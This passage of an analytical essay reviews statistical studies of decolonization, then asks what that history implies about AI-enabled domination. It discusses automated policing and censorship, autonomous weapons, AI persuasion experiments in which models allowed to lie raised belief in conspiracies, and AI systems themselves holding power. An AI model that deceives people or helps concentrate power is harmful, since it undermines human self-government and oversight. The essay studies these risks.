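A yearly chance of 13.9 percent adds up to about 78 percent over ten years, compared with about 10 percent for a colony that stays at 1 percent a year. No single condition in the table raises the chance nearly this much. The method multiplies the odds, so each condition adds more to the yearly chance when others are already present.

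Wimmer and Feinstein's estimates show fairly reliably that nation-states became more likely once national organizations existed, but not how much more likely. Within the usual statistical margin of error, such an organization multiplied the odds of a nation-state being created by anything from about 1.7 to 5.3. In another version, which compares each territory mainly with itself at other times, the coefficient for an organization is 3.60, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 37.

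An organization's effect may not come from ideas alone, because an organization also collects money, runs strikes and gives its members jobs. A colonial war may also begin because people hold a nationalist idea. Even if one organization has as much effect as between three and four wars, that ratio does not measure the effect of ideas relative to material causes.

Wimmer and Feinstein also relied on hindsight when they counted organizations. They included an organization only if it represented the nation in whose name the territory was eventually governed. A party in Senegal that worked only for a West African federation would not seem to qualify, since no such federation survived. This makes the link between organizations and nation-states look stronger than it would have looked to someone in Dakar in 1950, who did not know in which nation's name Senegal would be governed.

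### Wars elsewhere and independence next door

The finding about wars elsewhere in an empire supports an argument that is hard to prove from one colony's history. Wimmer and Feinstein give the example of France, which could have held West Africa cheaply in 1960 but was fighting in Algeria. They suggest that Mau Mau and the insurgency in Malaya likewise helped speed up independence for Ghana, which had no such war.

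Nationalist wars raised the chance that a nation-state would form elsewhere in the empire. This effect is not necessarily material, because a war in one colony might also inspire people in another. Wars unrelated to nationalism raised the chance too. They are less likely to have inspired anyone, and probably worked by using up the imperial centre's soldiers, money and attention.

Wars inside a territory are harder to interpret. Wimmer and Min found in *From Empire to Nation-State* (2006) that wars are much more likely during the change from empire to nation-state, and because of it. A war of independence can therefore be part of the event a researcher is trying to explain. In the 2010 study, wars inside a territory no longer had a clear effect after 1914, while wars elsewhere in the empire still did.

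The effects of neighbours and fellow colonies also have more than one possible explanation. Wimmer and Feinstein think that each new nation-state showed others that independence was possible and gave them allies. Indian independence did encourage nationalists in other British colonies. But colonies in the same empire also had the same rulers, so a change of policy in London or Paris could lead several to leave within a few years without imitating one another. The statistics would look much the same in either case.

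### The rise after 1945

To allow for changes that affected every territory at once, Wimmer and Feinstein included a flexible curve for the calendar year in their model. The curve stays level until the Second World War and then climbs steeply, so something besides organizations, wars and neighbours made nation-states more likely after 1945.

Crawford, Jackson or Reus-Smit could attribute this to the new norm. Wimmer and Feinstein point out that the curve would look the same if the cause was the power of the United States, which they describe as a champion of self-determination. It would also look the same if the growth of the world economy had made more small states viable. The French and British public may also have tired of their colonies, with or without a worldwide norm. All these changes happened in the same decades, so the curve cannot show how much each one contributed.

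Another version of the model replaces the curve with separate periods. Allowing for the other conditions, the odds of a new nation-state in 1956–65 were about twelve times those in 1816–20. The margin of error is very wide, but this was the only period between 1820 and 1985 that clearly stood out, though the years after 1985, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, did so even more. The organizations, wars and neighbours in the model therefore do not fully explain the independence of most of Africa.

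Wimmer and Feinstein also tested for worldwide diffusion by counting how many nation-states already existed. This number rises almost steadily over time, so the model could not separate its effect from that of time itself, and they call the estimate meaningless. Strang had found an effect of worldwide diffusion, but it disappears if one leaves out the years after 1955. Wimmer and Feinstein treat this as a weakness. Someone who thinks the norm mattered could answer that its effect should be strongest after 1955, so leaving those years out removes most of the evidence.

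These studies conclude that the worldwide spread of the nation-state does not predict individual cases well. This weakens theories about norms less than it might seem to, because a norm that reached every colony at about the same time might still help to explain why Ghana and Nigeria became independent within four years of each other, even though it cannot explain why Ghana did so first.

### What the study takes for granted

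The study's most important limit is that Wimmer and Feinstein assume, but do not test, that political movements around the world copied nationalism from Britain, France and the United States because those countries were powerful. They examine where nationalists succeeded once nationalist movements existed.

Wimmer and Feinstein's results show that, among places nationalist ideas could reach, nationalists did better when the old government was weak. The results therefore cannot show that ideas mattered less than wars. Literacy and railways might also have helped to spread nationalism without affecting when it succeeded. They did check whether literacy, railways or government spending predicted the founding of national organizations, but found no significant link once they allowed for differences between continents.

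The measure of power is also incomplete. It combines a country's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy use, population and cities into a share of the world total. Until the 1970s, a centre with a larger share was less likely to lose its territories. The relationship then reversed, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up while Moscow still had enormous military resources. Wimmer and Feinstein wonder whether Soviet leaders were unwilling to use their power or had become weak at home in ways the measure does not capture.

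The same question arises about Britain and France in Africa, where both eventually helped to arrange their colonies' independence instead of fighting it. The dataset records what a metropole could do but not what its leaders were willing to do, which is what a norm would be most likely to affect. In the data, Macleod's decision to give up Kenya after Britain had defeated Mau Mau would look like an unexplained failure to use power.

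### Democracies and colonial wars

In *Letting Go Without a Fight*, Goldsmith and He (2008) studied colonies and their rulers between 1900 and 1994 and tried to explain which ones went to war on the way to independence. Democratic metropoles were significantly less likely to fight such wars. Whether the colony itself was democratic made no clear difference.

They tried to find out which part of democracy was responsible. Legal and institutional limits on what a leader can do seemed to matter more than mass politics or competition between parties. Belgium's constitution, for example, did not let the government send conscripts to defend a colony unless they volunteered. But the finding seems to conflict with Spruyt's argument that a divided political system makes war more likely. Both could be right if some limits make it hard to start a war and others make it hard to stop one.

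Goldsmith and He also found that war was more likely when the colony was closer in strength to its ruler, and less likely when the empire was in decline. These findings support a material explanation of why some withdrawals were peaceful. They describe only a tendency, since the Dutch fought in Indonesia when they had barely recovered from German occupation.

The rule about democracies also had many exceptions. France fought in Indochina, Madagascar and Algeria under an elected parliament, and Britain fought in Malaya and Kenya. Among the European countries with overseas empires after 1945, only Portugal and Spain were dictatorships, so Portugal's three wars must strongly affect any comparison of democracies and dictatorships for those years.

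The many peaceful withdrawals are not independent of one another either. Lee and Paine note in *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (2017) that in 1960 France gave up all 13 of its remaining colonies south of the Sahara with more than a million people because of French politics and the war in Algeria, not events in those colonies. A dataset can count these as 13 peaceful withdrawals by a democracy, but they were closer to one decision, which France made partly because it was fighting in Algeria. Lee and Paine mainly study what followed decolonization, and they find that independence itself made no systematic difference to internal war, government revenue or income.

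### Different units and newer data

These results depend partly on which places a researcher counts. In a 2007 book, the political scientist Philip Roeder studied 336 provinces and colonies that existed during the twentieth century. He found that a province was more likely to become a nation-state if it governed itself, if the central government was in turmoil, and if its people had no share in national politics. The last condition fits what Lawrence found in the French Empire. Wimmer and Feinstein object that Roeder left out many self-governing provinces that never broke away, such as the American states and the Swiss cantons, which would make self-government seem more likely to lead to independence than it is.

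Their own list of territories has gaps too. It is based on the map of 2001, so it has no separate entry for Kurdistan, Tibet or South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. It also leaves out most countries smaller than about 20,000 square kilometres. That excludes Tuvalu and many other small islands, and norms explain their independence better than material causes do.

Even the dates of colonial rule are less certain than they seem. Britain declared Egypt independent in 1922 but kept control of its defence, and British troops stayed until 1956. A researcher who chooses 1922 cannot use Egypt as evidence about the effect of the Second World War. Bastian Becker's dataset, which Our World in Data uses, combines the start and end dates of colonial rule from four older datasets. It gives both the latest date and the average, and Becker filled in 25 missing dates by hand.

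*Visualizing Colonial Regimes* (Husemann, Kailitz and Meinecke 2026) describes a newer dataset that handles such cases better. It covers 1900 to 2025, with more than 29,000 observations, and treats colonies as political units in their own right. It also records sovereignty separately from the type of government. A territory counts as semi-sovereign only if the outside power controls nothing but foreign policy and defence and cannot veto or dissolve local institutions. By contrast, a widely used map of democracy in 1908 leaves much of central Africa blank and shows colonies in East Africa in nearly the same colour as independent monarchies in western Asia.

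The dataset also separates direct from indirect colonial rule, and records indirect rule only where local institutions had some real authority that did not come from the colonial government. Researchers could use this to test Robinson's theory, for example by asking whether empires lasted longer where they ruled through chiefs with their own authority. Husemann and colleagues use the data for interactive maps and diagrams and do not try to explain why colonies became independent.

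In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (2025), the largest recent study of nationalism's effects, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues give ideas more weight than Wimmer and Feinstein do. The average size of independent states halved during the twentieth century, which is a puzzle for the theory that war favours large states. In the chapter *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size*, Cederman and colleagues combine data on state borders with data on where ethnic groups lived. They find that ethnic nationalism was the main cause of the change, because states with many ethnic groups tended to lose territory.

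This works well for the Habsburg Empire and Yugoslavia, which broke up roughly along ethnic lines, but less well for Africa. Nigerians had a shared reason to object to British rule, but Nigeria kept its colonial borders and was ethnically divided. Cederman and colleagues concentrate on nations defined by ethnicity, while many anticolonial movements defined their nation by the colony. Wimmer and Feinstein found that the size of a territory's largest ethnic group made no difference to its chance of becoming a nation-state. Cederman and colleagues also set out to explain only the effects of nationalism, so their study, like Wimmer and Feinstein's, leaves open where nationalism came from.

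### Why regressions cannot settle the dispute

More data would help with some of these problems, but it would not improve the measures of ideas much. Researchers can measure railway track, a rough stand-in for industry, but not how many people in the Gold Coast believed in a Ghanaian nation in 1935 or how ashamed a British minister was of Hola. When a regression includes a roughly measured cause and a well measured one, it usually attributes some of the first cause's effect to the second.

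A more basic difficulty is that ideas often affect outcomes by changing costs. In the invented accounts earlier, a nationalist idea ended colonial rule by making repression too expensive. If a researcher controlled for the cost of repression in a regression on such colonies, the idea would seem to have no effect, because it acted only through that cost. If the researcher left the cost out, they might attribute to the idea the effect of a war that raised the cost at the same time. Adding more variables does not solve this, because the researcher must first decide what caused what, which is the point in dispute.

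The best way to address this problem is to find a cause that reached some colonies and not others for reasons unrelated to their politics. Lawrence did this by comparing occupied territories with unoccupied ones. Such a comparison is difficult to make for a worldwide norm. The closest case may be the UN trust territories, most of which came under international supervision because Germany had lost a war.

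Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent in December 1961, two years before neighbouring Kenya. This fits the idea that international supervision hastened independence, but Tanganyika also had far fewer white settlers. Rwanda and Burundi, both Belgian trust territories, became independent two years after the Belgian Congo, which was not supervised. French Cameroon and Togo became independent in 1960, along with most of French Africa. With so few cases and such mixed results, any general effect of supervision on timing is hard to detect.

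### Whether conquest could pay again

In *The political economy of imperialism, decolonization and development* (2011), Gartzke and Rohner try to explain why countries built empires and why they stopped wanting them. Ideas play little part in their theory. Industrial countries could conquer cheaply while they had much better weapons than the people they attacked. That advantage shrank as weapons and military methods spread. Meanwhile wages rose in the rich countries, so soldiers and administrators cost more.

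Economic development also made empires less valuable. A rich country earns more from industry and skilled work than from land and minerals, and a mine is easier to seize than an engineer's skills. If markets are open, a rich country can also buy what the mine produces. Countries held colonies partly in case a rival took the mine and refused to sell, so they had less need of them once the other great powers had stopped conquering.

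Portugal, the poorest colonizing country and the last to leave, fits this theory well because its conscripts were cheap. Gartzke and Rohner test their theory with statistics, but no yearly data exist on what holding each colony would have cost, so such tests must rely on broad measures such as national income. Those measures change slowly. Britain was only slightly richer in 1959 than in 1957, when its officials expected to keep most of its African colonies for at least another ten years.

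The theory also treats the cost of occupation mainly as a matter of wages and weapons, although that cost depends just as much on how many people resist. Guerrillas in Algeria were expensive to fight, even though their weapons were no better than the French army's, because other Algerians hid and fed them and Tunisia let them use its territory.

Gartzke and Rohner argue that conquest stopped because it was no longer profitable. They conclude that it could start again if occupying a country became much cheaper, or if countries could no longer rely on trade for what they needed. A strong norm against colonial rule might still hold governments back, but nobody has been able to test this because the norm spread while occupation was becoming more expensive.

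## What the history implies about control by advanced AI

Gartzke and Rohner warned that conquest could pay again if occupying a country became cheap. Advanced AI might make it cheap, by doing work for which rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. It might also help rulers decide what people read and what they learn about one another. Colonial history seems to suggest which of these would do more to stop people recovering the power to govern themselves:

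1. Colonized peoples recovered their independence, even though their rulers censored newspapers, ran schools and jailed critics.
2. Nationalist ideas were not decisive in this, and material causes did more.
3. So people whose rulers used AI to control information would have a better chance of recovering than people who had lost their material leverage to AI.

The conclusion may well be true, but it does not follow from the premises.

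### Who recovered, and from what

Books on decolonization are mostly about peoples who gained a state, which the first peoples of North America and Australia did not. Settlers there wanted land more than labour, soon outnumbered the people they had displaced, and had little to fear from a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its societies without a sudden takeover by machines, and uses Indigenous North Americans as an illustration. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and spread knowledge of their traditions, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

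This supports the conclusion better than any successful colony does, because many of these peoples kept a strong sense of being nations but lacked the leverage to act on it. Epidemics had also killed a large part of the population, which complicates the comparison.

The peoples who recovered had faced rather poor censors. Portugal's censors could not hide a war from the officers fighting it. French administrators in Morocco failed to see nationalism coming, even though they had been jailing activists for years. An administration that used AI to read every letter and listen to every telephone call would presumably have seen it coming. The history therefore shows that people can recover under poor censorship, but it includes no colony whose government knew what nearly everyone was saying.

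### A minor cause can still be necessary

Even if ideas contributed less than material causes to the end of empire, a ruler can block a recovery by removing any one thing it needs, however small that thing's share of the explanation.

In the last row of the invented accounts above, a smaller war and a weaker nationalist idea together make the government leave. The war adds more to the cost, so most people would call it the bigger cause. But the government stays if the police suppress the idea and keep protest at 5 percent.

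So a cause can be necessary even if it fails most tests of being decisive. If shared ideas and leverage were both necessary, a ruler could keep people subject by controlling either one. The conclusion therefore holds only if people could have recovered without the shared ideas.

Material causes could sometimes end imperial rule on their own. American forces ended Japanese rule in Korea, which no Korean movement could have done. In one of the invented accounts, a war doubles the cost of soldiers and officials, and the government leaves whatever its subjects believe. In both cases, the cause came from outside the colony. India fits the argument less well, because the national movement there does look necessary.

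The argument also uses "ideas" in two senses. Historians who doubt that ideas were decisive are usually thinking of nationalism, which had substitutes. West African railwaymen put France under pressure by asking for French wages, and Senghor wanted a federation. But controlling information means controlling much more than nationalist doctrine, including whether a railwayman up the line can find out that the men in Dakar are going to strike too. A large movement has no substitute for that knowledge. Evidence that people could do without nationalism therefore does not show that they could do without communication.

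A weaker version of the argument could still be right. Even if people need both ideas and leverage, AI might be better at destroying one than the other. But that depends on what AI can do, which we can't determine from colonial history.

### What AI could do to each kind of leverage

Kulveit and colleagues think that states and markets have served people tolerably well largely because states and markets needed people. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. The West African railwaymen could strike for five months and do real damage because nobody else could run all the trains. If AI systems and robots could run them, a strike would hurt only the strikers.

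However, the replacement would have to be almost complete. The Shah of Iran's government was funded mostly by oil revenue, so it depended little on taxpayers, but it still needed its oil workers, and their strike in late 1978 helped to bring it down. A country could automate most of its economy and a few thousand people might still be able to shut that economy down.

Oil states are also the usual comparison for how AI might affect taxation. Gandhi's followers and the people around Léopoldville refused to pay their taxes, but such a refusal matters less to a government funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by AI profits to become similarly indifferent to their citizens.

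The comparison is useful partly because oil states differ so much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the two countries, argue that such rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. If so, people who pay no taxes can still get hospitals if their rulers fear them, but automated policing could remove that leverage too. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it shares the money widely. Institutions can apparently survive, at least for some decades, after the state stops depending on its people in the ways that helped to create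 them.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that relies on soldiers cannot treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Both restraints mattered at the end of empire. British ministers doubted that Indian troops would fight for years against a government-in-waiting, and Portuguese captains overthrew their own prime minister, Caetano. Autonomous weapons would have no relatives among the people they were used against and no grievances about promotion. Control would pass to whoever could give them instructions, which might allow a handful of people to seize power without persuading thousands of others to join in or stand aside. Those people would also be much harder to overthrow than Caetano was.

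The same goes for administrators. An Indian magistrate in 1946 had to think about who would decide his promotion in 1955. An AI system doing his job would have no promotion to consider. Kulveit and colleagues add that, unlike human officials, AI systems would not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. But this is true only if their rulers control them, which is a demanding condition.

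Kulveit and colleagues say less about the other two kinds of leverage that mattered to colonies, so the rest is mostly inferred from the history. Rival powers helped subjects who could not win alone. Tunisia sheltered the Algerian rebels' army, and the United States used a loan to get Britain out of Egypt. This might not change if several countries have AI systems of similar strength, since each would have reasons to embarrass the others. A government with a long lead in AI would be harder to pressure. If AI-assisted rule covered the whole world, its subjects would have no outside country to shelter or support them.

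Voters in the colonizing country restrained their governments mainly when they bore some of the burden or learned about an atrocity. Portugal's conscripts could tell their families about the war despite the censors, but a country that sent machines to fight would have no conscripts to do so. Its voters could still object on principle, as Enoch Powell did over the killings at Hola, but only if somebody told them what had happened.

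When rulers use AI to control their own country, the people they control are also the voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws and lose little by ignoring people who contribute little.

These are arguments about what could happen, supported by historical analogies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume technical progress in AI will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If progress stopped while governments still needed some soldiers and technicians, people would keep some leverage, though less than they have now.

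Another objection from the history is that material leverage was not necessary everywhere. Tuvalu became independent with almost none. Pensioners in rich countries cannot usefully strike, yet governments pay them a great deal, partly because they vote and partly because most people think governments should. The norm that led to Tuvalu's independence came partly from earlier movements in colonies that did have leverage, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without them. But people who had lost all their leverage would depend on what their rulers believed they owed them, so ideas would matter more for them than they did in India.

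Treating the two kinds of control as alternatives may also be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. A government whose economy needs engineers has to let many people study, travel and talk. If AI did the engineering, censorship would do less harm to the economy.

### What experiments have found about persuasion

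The best experimental evidence on information concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

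The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online survey panel, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

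| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied.

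In the fourth experiment, each person could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

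A ruler would probably want to influence people without their noticing, which seems harder than persuading them openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

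The two studies are compatible, because AI can win an argument with people who have agreed to have one, but most people do not choose to argue with a chatbot about economic policy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example from the 2026 American midterm elections. Only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its AI chatbot, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

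### Persuasion is not censorship or surveillance

This evidence alone suggests that information control by AI is a modest threat, as in the argument from colonial history, but the experiments tested only persuasion. Participants could still read newspapers, talk to their friends and close the window. Nobody blocked other sources, recorded what participants told their neighbours or punished them for it.

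Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into an open argument. A dictatorship could, for instance by making children discuss politics with an AI tutor every week or by allowing only one chatbot in the country. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls what a platform recommends. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI's persuasiveness will translate easily into real influence, but he distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

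Other people's freedom to answer back also matters. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory, as well as lower it. A later correction undid the damage, and instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced how much they could mislead people. Both remedies are reassuring in a free country, but under a censor nobody could issue the correction, and the ruler would write the models' instructions.

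A ruler can prevent a revolt without changing anyone's mind. Arresting the leaders of Congress did not stop the Quit India revolt, because students and peasants went ahead without them. AI surveillance might have found the students and peasants too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. No experiment has tested this, and an ethical one would be hard to design. North Korea is the closest existing example of near-total information control, but its government also controls jobs, food and the army, so we can't tell from its survival which kind of control matters more.

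AI could help people to resist, too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues, finds sizable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions and giving money. These effects did not necessarily match the effects on opinion. An opposition could use such a system to bring people out to protest, and a government could use it to keep them at home. Hackenburg and colleagues think that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists against richer opponents, but also that the companies supplying it could decide which positions their models will argue for. Much would depend on whether dissidents could run a capable model on their own machines. If they had to use the government's, the government could learn their plans.

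### Empires were unusually weak rulers

Colonial rulers were far from home and badly outnumbered, so they had to govern through local people. Software can be copied, so a government with enough computers could staff every district with as many AI officials as it liked, without recruiting anyone locally.

Colonial rulers could also leave a colony without losing power at home. Macmillan could give up Kenya and remain prime minister of Britain. People who used AI to dominate their own country could not withdraw from it, and might expect prison or worse if they lost. They would be more like the white settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia, who resisted giving up power much harder than politicians in Paris and London did. The invented accounts do not describe a ruler in that position, because they assume a government that can compare costs and benefits and then leave.

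Rivalries between empires, and arguments within them, also gave colonial subjects chances to resist. AI-assisted rulers might quarrel too, especially if several had comparable systems. But most of these differences suggest that either kind of control would be harder to end than colonial rule was.

People today have an advantage over colonized peoples, who had to recover power after losing it, often generations later. Most people in democracies still have votes, jobs that somebody needs done, and armies made up of their fellow citizens. They can use that leverage now to limit what governments and companies do with AI, which is probably much easier than recovering it after losing it.

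### Rule by people with AI, and rule by AI

Everything so far applies best to people who rule with the help of AI. They would still grow old, fall out with each other and have children who might be ashamed of them. Some would hold moral beliefs that an opponent could appeal to, as Las Casas did with the Spanish court. Their AI systems might also refuse some orders. In the study by Costello and colleagues, one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. The company that trained it chose this behavior, and a ruler who controlled the training could choose differently.

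If AI systems held power, we could learn much less from this history. Colonial governments left for reasons that depended on human needs and loyalties, such as tired conscripts, government debt, and concern about voters and reputation. An AI system might face no equivalent pressures. No one knows whether it would accept a norm against ruling over others or have its own reasons to treat people well. People's prospects might then depend mainly on what its developers had trained it to value, a kind of influence that colonies never had over their rulers.

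The two kinds of rule may also be hard to separate. In Robinson's theory, colonial rulers lost their empires when the intermediaries they depended on stopped cooperating. Someone who seized power with AI in place of soldiers and officials would depend on AI just as heavily, and would have dismissed most of the people who could have monitored it. The AI systems would then hold the leverage that Indian magistrates and policemen once had, and the ruler would have to hope that they never used it.
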